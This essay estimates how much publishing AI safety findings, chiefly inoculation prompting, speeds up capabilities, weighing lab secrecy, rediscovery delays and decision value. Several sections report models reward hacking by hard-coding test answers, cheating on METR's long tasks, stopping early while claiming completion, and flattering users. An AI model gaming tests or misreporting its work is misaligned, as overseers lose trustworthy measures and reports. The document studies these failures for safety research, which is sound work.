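# Estimating how much a published finding about AI dispositions speeds up AI capabilities

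## What is being estimated

Some AI safety researchers study how training gives a language model its tendencies, such as whether it admits mistakes or hides them, whether it flatters the user, and whether it cheats on a test when cheating is easier than solving the problem. A disposition finding is a result about how training produces, changes or removes such a tendency. Researchers publish these findings to make AI systems safer, but developers also read them, and a model that cheats less or follows instructions better is usually worth more to its developer. Safety research can therefore speed up AI capabilities as a by-product. The literature calls this effect spillover, or a capabilities externality.

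The marginal capability uplift of a single publication is the capability progress that occurs with publication minus the progress that would have occurred without it. This uplift is easy to overstate, because the leading laboratories may already know a finding that is new to its authors, and a true and interesting finding may be of no use to anyone training a model.

### Dispositions and capabilities

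A capability is what a model can do when it is trying, as measured by success on tasks. A disposition is what a model tends to do when several behaviours are within its ability. Some researchers call this a "propensity", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin in which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It isn't obvious what trying means for a language model. In practice, evaluators write a clear prompt, supply suitable tools, perhaps train the model a little on the task format, and measure how well it can be made to perform.

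Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference mathematically. The standard statistical model of test-taking gives the probability of success on a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A tendency behaves differently, because there can be too much of it as well as too little. Suppose a model with a liking for red must pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, the slightest preference for red makes it fail; if the blue pot holds $200, it can afford a much stronger preference. So each task gets a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the probability of success is proportional to

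σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

which is high only when the tendency θ lies between the limits. Remove the upper limit and the ordinary ability formula comes back. Across six families of models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted task success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

That result makes it hard to separate dispositions cleanly from capabilities. If a tendency helps determine the score, changing the tendency can raise the score without changing the model's abilities.

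Instruction-following is the most familiar case that is hard to classify as a disposition or a capability. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant, so it may answer a question with three more questions. Its score is then weak evidence of what it could do. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a replication study, measured the persuasiveness of the base model Qwen2-7B at about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, where an earlier paper had reported about 0.08. It attributes the gap to small differences in prompting. Where a better prompt recovers the score, the model already had the capability, and assistant training mostly adds a disposition to use it. But keeping track of long instructions with many conditions is a capability, because a model that can't do it will fail however the prompt is worded.

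Persistence on long tasks is harder to classify as a capability or a disposition. A model can fail a day-long programming job because some step is too hard for it, or because it stops after an hour and reports that the work is complete. Repeated attempts help distinguish these causes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. If a model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, it has lost the ability to do some of the work. Another model might solve nine tasks on some attempts but none of them on all four, which means it has kept the ability but become less reliable. Both models could have the same average score.

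Definitions of capability differ in how much reliability they require. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's reach if the chance p of solving it in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. A model that finishes a task 2% of the time has the capability by this definition. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so this model has about an 87% chance of finishing the task at least once in a hundred attempts. It lacks the capability by Harding and Sharadin's definition, unless giving up early counts as ceasing to try. If a model always stops after an hour, repeated attempts won't show whether it could have continued. Testing that requires changing the prompt or the surrounding software so that the model does continue.

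Ability and tendency can also be separated quite clearly in reward hacking on coding tests, where a model gets the score without doing the task, for example by writing code that returns the answer the test expects. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two models on examples of exploits and then gave them 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

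The effect on measured capability can be large. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Research & Development World reported that the time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR regarded none of the figures as robust. A finding that stopped the model from cheating could raise or lower its score, depending on the scoring rule.

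In estimating uplift, we can classify a result as a disposition finding by what it changes in the model, and judge its capability effect by how many tasks the model completes under the prompts and tools a developer would use, with cheating counted as failure. A finding can then be about dispositions and still have a capability effect, which makes the estimate worth attempting. For example, a laboratory that uses a model for its own research gains from the model's persistence much as it would from its skill.

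### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means asking for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. It is a good finding to use as an example throughout the estimate because it concerns a disposition, takes almost no effort to apply, and bears on a problem that developers have commercial reasons to solve. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it in supervised fine-tuning, where a model trains further on example prompts paired with responses.

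In their coding experiment, the researchers took a public collection of short Python problems, each with a test that the solution should pass, and replaced every proper solution with a cheat. For example, if the problem is to write a function that adds two numbers, and the visible test checks that 2 and 3 give 5, the cheat is a function that always returns 5. A model trained on this data learns to write functions that return whatever answer passes the visible test. To inoculate the model, they left the responses alone and added a sentence to each training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", with a further clause requiring the code to fail on everything else. After training, they removed the sentence and gave the model new problems. They counted a solution as correct if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones, and as reward hacking if it passed the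 visible test and failed the others.

The inoculated model, Qwen 2 7B base, wrote more correct solutions and fewer cheats than the same model trained without the added sentence. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it did better than before fine-tuning, although every training example was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the cheating examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. As in the instruction-following case, part of what looks like a gain in coding ability is probably a gain in the tendency to answer in the required form. When half the data were honest solutions, the model improved on its starting performance with every inoculation prompt.

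Two controls make the result more convincing. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as a request to avoid the language C#, worked much worse. So did Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, a simpler remedy that leaves the training prompts unchanged and adds an instruction to behave well only when the model is in use. Each main result is an average over at least five training runs.

The other three experiments have the same structure. The last column of the table gives the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it worked as an inoculation.

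| Task | Model | Unwanted lesson in the data | What the inoculation prompt did | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Qwen 2 7B base, Mixtral Instruct | Returning the expected test answer | Asked for code that passes only the given test | 0.57 (Mixtral) |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Scoring reviews that mention ambiance higher | Asked for higher scores when ambiance comes up | 0.90 |
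| Greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with the user's answer | Told the model that the user was right | 0.57 |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B base | Insulting the other person | Asked for a mean or harassing reply | 0.69 |

In the restaurant data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a sentiment of 3 or 4 and the rest had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model relying on the shortcut would lose accuracy. The best of six inoculation prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. The arithmetic data had 1,000 examples, and the user was right in all of them. Most prompts asserting that the user was correct made the model less sycophantic later. They also slightly lowered its accuracy on greatest common divisors but raised it on a related kind of problem. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but the same sentence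 beginning with "Respond" worked far less well. On the Reddit data, which had about 24,000 training pairs, four of five prompts reduced harassment below the level that Pure Tuning, Safe Testing achieved, and the replies became slightly more persuasive.

A developer would also want to know how inoculation affects a model trained on data that contain no bad behaviour, since most real data sets are mostly clean. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss on the tasks themselves, though general instruction-following declined after training on the Reddit data.

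### Why it might work

The explanation that Wichers and colleagues propose is that training changes a model only so far as the model isn't already doing what the data show. If the prompt alone gets the model to cheat, the cheating examples have little left to teach it. They sketch this as an equation. The change in a trait in ordinary use, with no inoculation prompt present, is

k × (T* − Tₛ),

where T* is the level of the trait that the training data reward, Tₛ is the level the model already shows with the inoculation prompt before training, and k is the share of the learning that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the data reward cheating every time, the prompt by itself produces cheating 80% of the time, and k is one half. Twenty percentage points remain to be learned, and ten of them carry over. Without inoculation, a model that began by cheating 5% of the time would move the full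 95 points. The same k applies to the skill the developer does want, so a prompt that keeps too much of the learning to itself will hold back the coding lessons too.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who studied the technique at the same time and named it, describe the mechanism similarly in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They say the prompt makes the trait less surprising, and so reduces the pressure on the model to change globally. They tested this directly with an inoculation prompt that depended on an invented association. The prompt had no effect on a model that had never learned the association, but it worked once they had taught the model the association.

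This explanation fits less well with the results for Qwen 2 base, which several prompts inoculated even though none made it cheat before training, apparently because it follows instructions badly. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* offers a different account, in which the model quickly learns to attach the bad behaviour to the prompt and then has no need to learn it in general. But a model can attach any lesson to any fixed pattern in its training prompts, including lessons the developer wanted to keep. In the paper's seven experimental set-ups, irrelevant sentences sometimes suppressed traits too, and fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Using thousands of rephrasings of the prompt usually brought the wanted trait back, but often the unwanted one too. An attempt to repeat the coding experiment was inconclusive.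 The paper also points out that a prompt which fully describes the cheating response may stop the model from learning anything at all, which would look like successful inoculation. Its authors still think that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect where the method works well, which seems a fair reading of their evidence.

### What the method does not do

Wichers and colleagues list several limitations. The developer has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance. The correlations in the table are too noisy to identify the best prompt reliably. Longer training seemed to weaken the protection in the coding and Reddit experiments. Inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when prompted to, and one of these, Qwen 2.5 base, also complied more often with harmful requests in general. All their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but the reward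 hacking that worries developers arises largely in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own attempts.

Later work has partly filled that last gap. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied an inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning on two Qwen models. The models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time with the prompt and almost stopped when it was removed. This is encouraging, though the models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters and were tested in a purpose-built environment.

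The suppressed behaviour can come back, so inoculation does not give developers a way to remove it from every context. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning led models to identify as Hitler. One inoculation prompt removed this entirely when there was no system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), but the rate was 90% when the inoculation prompt was restored. Under a different inoculation prompt, the models gave misaligned answers to a set of general questions 6% of the time, compared with 11% without inoculation, and some harmless-looking system prompts raised the rate considerably. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that revive the behaviour most strongly tend to put the model into an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces.

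The arithmetic result has held up worst. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the test so that the model could not take shortcuts, and tried 16 prompts in each of two positions. Putting the prompt after the user's message cut agreement with false answers by 20.9 percentage points on average. But genuine corrections stayed below 0.6% in every condition, and the model instead refused, hedged or gave no usable answer. Wichers and colleagues had measured how often the model confirmed a wrong answer, and that rate can fall a lot without the model becoming more useful.

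### Two worlds

The marginal capability uplift is the difference in capability progress between two histories that are identical until the day the researchers finish their paper. In one they publish it, and in the other they keep it to themselves while everyone else carries on as before.

The uplift differs from the total usefulness of the result, which compares a laboratory that has the technique with one that never gets it. Inoculation prompting might save a developer months of trouble with reward hacking, but its publication would have an uplift of zero for that developer if its staff were already using the method. The uplift is also separate from the safety benefit. Publication may lead laboratories to train models that cheat and deceive less, and that benefit needs its own comparison of the worlds with and without publication. People who think a technique is good for safety are easily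 tempted to lower their estimate of the uplift, but the safety benefit belongs in a separate estimate.

For one laboratory, the estimate can take this form:

U = (1 − p) × τ × q × g

Here p is the probability that the laboratory already has the result. The rediscovery delay τ is the expected number of months the laboratory would otherwise have needed to find the result itself. The variable q is the probability that the result changes a training decision (a choice about data, objectives, environments, compute or release), and g is the proportional gain in the rate of capability progress while the change is in force.

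The factor 1 − p is there because publication gives the laboratory nothing if it already has the result. If it doesn't, publication gives it a head start of τ months, which matters only if the laboratory acts on the result, with probability q. If it does act, it makes 1 + g months of progress for each month of the head start. After that, it would have had the result anyway, so progress is equally fast with or without publication and the lead stops growing. U is therefore measured in months of progress at the laboratory's usual pace, and a 1% gain that lasts ten months adds a tenth of a month. The gain g can also be negative, since a technique that reduces accuracy somewhat, as inoculation did on greatest common divisors, could slow capability progress slightly and still be worth adopting for safety.

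The formula is an explanatory aid, not an established model. It combines considerations that people raise in the literature when they discuss spillover, and is mainly useful for identifying which factor a disagreement is about.

Multiplying separate averages of the factors treats them as independent, but they aren't. If a technique brings a large and obvious gain, laboratories are more likely to have found it already, and those that haven't will find it sooner. A high g then goes with a high p and a short τ, so the product overstates the uplift. Laboratories also tend to adopt what works, so q and g rise together, which makes the product understate the uplift. The best remedy is to estimate each factor on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold, so that the delay is estimated for a laboratory that lacks the result and the gain for one that has decided to use it.

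The estimate leaves out follow-on research. When a technique is published, other researchers extend it. If a laboratory had instead found the technique alone within a few months, it would not have had their work to read. Inoculation prompting has already led to tests in reinforcement learning, studies of when the behaviour returns, and much advice on wording. Some of this work makes the method easier to use, and some, like the sycophancy result, gives developers reasons not to use it, so the omission doesn't bias the estimate in an obvious direction.

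Laboratories also differ in all four factors, and adding up their values of U doesn't give the progress of the field. If a laboratory two years behind the leaders gains a month, the most capable system in the world doesn't improve. Uplift to the leaders matters most if the concern is how soon the first dangerous system arrives. Laboratories further back matter a good deal if the concern is how many developers will soon have such a system, or whether competitors are close enough behind to make the leaders hurry. These laboratories are also the most likely to learn something from a published paper.

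## Whether the leading laboratories already know the result

Laboratories rarely announce what they know, so estimates of p and τ rely on indirect evidence. Staff talk about their work, within limits, and companies sometimes disclose a technique long after adopting it. The affiliations listed on a paper show which organisations had the result before publication. If several groups reach the same result around the same time, a laboratory working on the problem has probably found it too, or soon will.

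The estimate also depends on what counts as having a result. One laboratory may employ a researcher who thought of inoculation prompting but never tried it. Another may have tried it on a small model, and a third may have shown on something close to a commercial model that it reduces cheating with little loss of skill. The formula assumes that a laboratory that already has the result gains nothing from publication, which is true of the third laboratory but not the first. So p is best defined as the probability that a laboratory already has enough evidence to act on.

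### What insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 essay for the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck estimated the advantage of working inside an AI company. He imagined being able to see everything he would know n months from now, including rumours, and asked how large n would have to be for him to value this as much as an employee's access to private information. He guessed about 2.5 months. He reports that the company staff he asked tended to give similar figures, and he would like someone to do a proper survey.

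Buck ranks safety research, model capabilities and algorithms, but doesn't give a separate number of months for each. He puts safety first because employees know much more than outsiders about how companies train current models to behave well, which problems come up and how staff deal with them. His main example is character training, which gives a model a particular personality and set of values. Companies have published little detail about it.

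Buck ranks knowledge of model capabilities second. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months. Buck thinks such gaps have shrunk because competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. He ranks algorithms last, partly because models with freely downloadable weights are not far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data. He also thinks most of the remaining algorithmic secrets don't matter for safety.

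The 2.5 months measures how far a well-connected outsider trails insiders across everything a safety researcher cares about, so it should not be used as τ, which measures how long a laboratory would take to catch up with outsiders on one result. The ranking is more useful because disposition findings fall mostly in the area where Buck thinks insiders have the largest advantage. A method for stopping a production model from cheating therefore deserves a higher p than a new architecture invented at a university. This is uncertain, though, since a commenter on Buck's essay thought that companies were already fairly open about character training.

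According to the essay, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. So p was 1 for those two companies, at least among some of the staff. But Buck thinks relatively little information has ever been common knowledge across the frontier companies without also being public. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies knew about reinforcement learning with chains of thought, in which a model learns to reason in writing before answering, while OpenAI was keeping quiet about it.

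That last story is hearsay. If it is true, people at a leading laboratory misjudged what their rivals knew about one of the most important techniques of the period. An employee's claim that everyone already knows a result is decent evidence about their own company but weak evidence about its competitors. The employee may not even know everything their own company knows, because companies restrict some information to particular teams. Buck guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway between that of an outsider like him and that of the chief executive.

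### Disclosures and author lists

Later disclosures can settle whether a laboratory already knew a result, but only if they show when it did the work. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Both models appeared after the two papers of October 2025, so the disclosure is good evidence that the company adopted the method but weak evidence that it used the method before publication. To raise p, a disclosure would have to concern an earlier experiment or training run. Disclosures are also selective, since a company has little reason to announce that it learned a useful method from somebody else's paper.

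The author list is more informative for inoculation prompting. Wichers and colleagues did the research in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Two of them worked at Anthropic, and the rest came from the fellowship programme, the mentoring programme MATS, Constellation and Redwood Research. Anthropic did not need the publication to learn of the result, so its p is close to 1. The remaining doubt is whether the research supervisors had told the people who train Anthropic's commercial models.

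The paper lists nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so other evidence is needed to estimate p, the probability that a laboratory already knows the result, for those two. A single average for "the leading laboratories" would hide the difference between them and Anthropic. If p is 1 for Anthropic and 0.4 for each of the other two, the average is 0.6, but all of the uplift goes to the other two.

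### What a laboratory's silence shows

A laboratory that has published nothing on the subject may still have the result. The more likely it would have been to publish the result, the stronger the evidence from its silence that it lacks it. Suppose we start at even odds that a laboratory has the result. If it would have published such a result 60% of the time, its silence lowers the probability that it has one to about 29%. If it would have published only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%.

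Companies account for a smaller share of conference papers than they once did. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of papers at ten leading conferences for company funding. The share reporting it rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The proportion with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined notably.

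Growing secrecy could explain part of this. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish work close to commercial use, and that the work they do submit may no longer give them a competitive advantage. They also found that since 2018 industry papers have documented code, data and methods more fully than academic papers, which would fit that explanation.

However, a falling share doesn't necessarily mean that companies are publishing less. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so industry could have published more papers every year and still had a smaller share. Preprints show this pattern. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the number of AI preprints written entirely in industry grew by 11.9% from 2021 to 2022 and by 25.8% the year after, while the number of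 academic ones grew by 18.6% and then 55.8%. Gnewuch and Ruas also think that large companies may be moving to preprints and their own websites. "Industry" here includes many companies, only a handful of which train frontier models.

The publication data give a reason not to infer much from a laboratory's silence about a result, but they don't show how much any particular laboratory is withholding. The evidence is even more mixed for disposition findings, because some companies publish a good deal of safety research but say little about how they train their products.

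### How much private technique matters

If private knowledge gave some laboratories a large advantage, their models should perform better than their computing budgets predict. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such an advantage in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The regression is

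ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε,

where y is a model's score after correcting for lucky guesses and c is its training compute. The term δ depends only on the period in which the model came out, so it picks up progress that developers share. The term ν depends only on the developer and picks up any lasting advantage of one company over others. Whatever is peculiar to the individual model ends up in ε.

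Any of these effects can be expressed as an equivalent increase in compute. The coefficient β is 0.789, and δ is 0.692 higher for the latest period than for the earliest. Shared progress between those periods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in performance, the developer for about 14%, and shared progress for roughly 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Developers differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute. Small developers would have needed 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same performance, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek.

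The results differ for frontier models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best from the latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. They also compared an early model that reached 15% with the smallest later model from a major developer to do so. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the change in log-odds, the regression's dependent variable. The contributions don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

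| Source of the change | Best model, early to late | Smaller model reaching 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone more than accounts for the improvement in the top scores. At lower scores, developers cut the compute needed to reach 15% by a factor of 50, and shared and private techniques contributed about equally to that reduction.

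This supports Buck's view that frontier companies don't have much secret sauce, at least in the sense of private tricks that keep one of them ahead. It is much weaker evidence about p. When people say that the laboratories already know a result, they mean that every leading laboratory knows it and none has published it. Such a technique would raise all their scores together, so the regression would count it as shared progress, along with everything in the open literature.

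Better data and engineering also raise the developer term, so it isn't a clean measure of secrets either. It is also very imprecise for the companies of most interest here. OpenAI's estimate is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, and Anthropic's is 0.74 with a standard error of 0.66, so the main regression can't distinguish either company from a small developer.

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge limits in the data. They left out ten reasoning models, including o1, and frontier progress appeared somewhat less dependent on scale when they added them back. They also had to use outside estimates of training compute for several large closed models, though the main pattern held without those models. Multiple-choice scores are also a poor guide to the value of disposition findings. A technique that stops a model from faking work on long programming tasks could be valuable to a developer without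 changing the model's MMLU-Pro score.

Two of the results bear on p and τ. Among models from the same major developer, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Specialisation and experiments probably explain much of this gap, but a company still probably doesn't apply everything its staff know to every model it trains. Mertens and colleagues also infer from the lasting differences between developers that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. If so, a τ of a few weeks is too short for many techniques, though the inference is weak where the advantage comes from data that a rival can't copy.

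### Multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. Discoveries that seem to belong to one person were often being pursued by other researchers, who stopped when they saw the result in print. If Merton is right, a lone paper on an AI disposition is weak evidence that nobody else was close to the same finding.

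Multiple discoveries of the same result can be decades apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and botanists arrived at them again 34 years later, in 1900. To learn anything about τ, we need to know how far apart the discoveries were and whether one group had help from another.

Wichers and colleagues released their paper on inoculation prompting on the same day as Tan and colleagues, who worked from the Center on Long-Term Risk, University College London, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute. According to their joint announcement, the two groups found out about each other's work too late to merge their projects but early enough to agree on a name and a release date. The shared date therefore shows that both groups had results by then, but not which group had them first or by how much.

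A third paper, by Azarbal and colleagues, applied much the same idea to reinforcement learning at about the same time. It should not be counted as a third independent discovery, because Azarbal, Gillioz and Wichers signed both that paper and the one by Wichers and colleagues. The other two groups are more loosely connected. Tan and colleagues thank Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who co-wrote the Wichers paper, for feedback and discussions. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, was among their supporters. Shared funders, mentors and fellowship programmes can lead separate groups to the same problem, and a remark from one adviser can give two groups the same idea.

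Some of what the groups had in common, though, was in published papers that any laboratory could read. One paper from earlier in 2025 introduced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code becomes badly behaved in general. It reported that this did not happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Tan and his co-author Niels Warncke had also worked on that paper. Chen and colleagues had published a related method that pushes a model's internal state towards the unwanted trait during training.

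How much to discount the coincidence depends on where the two groups got the idea. If both got it from the same published paper, they are not independent. But a laboratory that read the paper had the same chance to think of it, so the coincidence still suggests a short τ. If both got it from a conversation with the same mentor, a laboratory outside that circle had no such chance, and the two discoveries are little more evidence of a short τ than one would be. Inoculation prompting involves both kinds of connection, and the acknowledgements don't show where the idea first came up.

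### From arrivals to months

A rough calculation shows how much the discount matters. Suppose the search for inoculation prompting began with the emergent misalignment paper in February 2025 and ended with the two papers in October, eight months later. The field then produced one discovery every four months if the two papers were independent, or one every eight months if they amount to a single discovery. With a constant chance of discovery from month to month, those are also the expected waits for another discovery had neither group published. Two arrivals are far too few for a reliable rate, and the starting date is debatable, so these figures are only a starting point.

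The wait also depends on the field as a whole. Suppose twenty groups could each find a result in 80 months on average, working alone. On average, the first of them will find it in about four months. A laboratory that would have needed years can therefore have a short τ, provided that whoever finds the result next publishes it. If the next discoverer is another company that keeps it secret, the laboratory has to find the result itself, which may happen much sooner than average if it has a large team working on reward hacking and much later if it doesn't.

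The uplift from publishing depends heavily on whether one group or both groups would otherwise have withheld their papers. If only Wichers and colleagues had held theirs back, Tan and colleagues would still have released theirs, and every laboratory would have learned the basic technique on the same day. The uplift from the Wichers paper alone is therefore limited to whatever it added, such as the evidence that the method preserves coding skill. The four or eight months apply to a joint decision by both groups.

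With p = 0.6 and τ = 4 months, the expected advance from publication is (1 − 0.6) × 4 = 1.6 months. This is how much earlier the laboratory gets the result on average. The advance is zero in six cases out of ten and four months in the other four. In the example with three laboratories, it is zero for Anthropic and 2.4 months for each of the others, which also averages 1.6 months. If the two papers count as a single discovery and τ is eight months, the expected advance doubles to 3.2 months. The formula then multiplies the expected advance by q and g to estimate capability progress.

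New evidence about p usually changes τ too, because laboratories that have missed an obvious result are often the ones that aren't looking for it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a laboratory lacks the result but has a team that would find it in two months, and a 20% chance that it lacks the result and has no team, in which case it would need six months. Then p is 0.6 and the average τ is four months. Now suppose we learn that if there is a team, it has already succeeded. This raises p to 0.8, but it also raises τ to six months, because the laboratory can now lack the result only if it has no team. The expected advance is therefore 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months. Leaving τ at four would give 0.8 months, which is too low.

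### "They already know it"

Researchers who want to publish often say that the leading laboratories already know the result. This claim is reasonable when the finding concerns a problem that every developer encounters in training, the remedy takes little effort to try, and several unconnected groups have found it. Inoculation prompting meets the first two conditions well and the third in part. Even when the claim is true, publishing the finding can still speed up capabilities.

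A laboratory may know a result only as a hunch. Another commenter on Buck's essay described people inside laboratories working on a direction years before the laboratory knows that it will work. Many of these ideas fail, so when outsiders publish a careful test showing that one works, the people who already had the idea learn that it is worth their time, and they may learn which version to try. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone at a laboratory has thought of a technique and a 60% chance that the laboratory has tested it properly. An author who sets p to 0.9 instead of 0.6 will estimate only a quarter of the correct expected advance.

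Publication can also help staff persuade their managers. A researcher's request to put instructions to cheat in a company's training data sounds reckless, but it is easier to approve when two outside groups have reported that the method works and described its side effects. In such a case the laboratory already knew the result but had not agreed to use it, so setting p to 1 would hide a real effect of publication. However, a third commenter on the essay pointed out that employees who are sure they have the secret to some capability may disregard outside research on it, in which case a publication has less influence than its quality would suggest.

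The claim also depends on who "they" are. Even if the top few companies all know a technique, the developers behind them may not. One commenter thought that trade secrets flow much more readily between the leading laboratories than from those laboratories to open-source developers. This means the leaders' values of p are correlated, because if one has learned a secret, the others are more likely to have learned it too. It also suggests a lower p and a longer τ for everyone else. Mertens and colleagues found that technique matters more below the frontier than at it, so the laboratories most likely to learn something new from a paper may also have the most use for it.

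### Automated research and the rediscovery delay

All these delays are estimates for rediscovery by people. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which Claude worked as an automated alignment researcher on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreak attempts. Claude proposed and tested changes to training, and for each failure it found one that improved the target score without reducing capabilities. On deception, its best method closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best methods also worked on safety tests withheld during the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had used. An earlier Anthropic study had found that automated researchers outperformed people at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

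These results measure how much of a gap was closed, not how soon, so they don't translate directly into months. They do make it plausible that τ is falling for disposition findings about failures that a laboratory knows about and can measure with a test. The laboratory can have automated researchers try many remedies at once. It needn't rediscover the published technique, because any other fix that works as well would end the advantage that publication gave it. Reward hacking on coding tests is a candidate, since developers know about the problem and can measure it with hidden tests.

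The delay should shrink less for findings that reveal a problem nobody was looking for. Before the emergent misalignment paper, a laboratory had no particular reason to check whether training on insecure code would change a model's answers to unrelated questions, and an automated researcher can't improve a score that nobody has thought of measuring. Anthropic was also reporting on its own model, and the largest models in the study may still have been quite different from the ones a frontier laboratory sells. A fix that works on the studied models may need more trials before anyone uses it in an expensive training run.

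Uplift can stay the same even when τ gets shorter. Buck points out that as AI research speeds up, two months of information may represent far more than they do now. If automation doubles the pace of all research at a laboratory and cuts τ from four months to two, the laboratory makes as much progress in those two months as it used to make in four. For a given q and g, having the result early then adds as much progress as it did before. It adds less only if automation speeds up the search for this result more than it speeds up the rest of the laboratory's work.

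Automation will also make multiple discovery harder to interpret. Groups that ask the same model similar questions may well get similar ideas, so a cluster of papers could come from one suggestion repeated many times. As with ideas drawn from a published paper, this weakens the evidence less if the leading laboratories can also use that model, because they could have received the same suggestion.

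## Whether the result changes a training decision

A laboratory can learn something new from a paper, believe it, and still train its models exactly as before. The factor q, the probability that a result changes a training decision, accounts for this. Decision analysis defines precisely when information matters to a choice, and by that definition many interesting findings matter very little.

### The value of information

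Howard (1966), an engineer at Stanford, objected to measuring information by probabilities alone, as the mathematical theory of communication does. By that measure, learning that you have lost all your money is no more informative than learning what is for supper, provided the two were equally likely. Howard wanted a measure that also took account of the consequences. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity x before someone makes a decision. The value of the offer is the expected payoff with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected payoff without it:

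V = Eₓ[maxₐ E(v | a, x)] − maxₐ E(v | a)

Here, a is the action, v is the payoff, and E is an expected value. In the first term, the decision-maker learns x and then picks the best action for that x. In the second, they pick the action that is best on average. If the same action is best for every x, the two terms are equal and V is zero. A result therefore has decision value only if at least one possible finding would change the best action.

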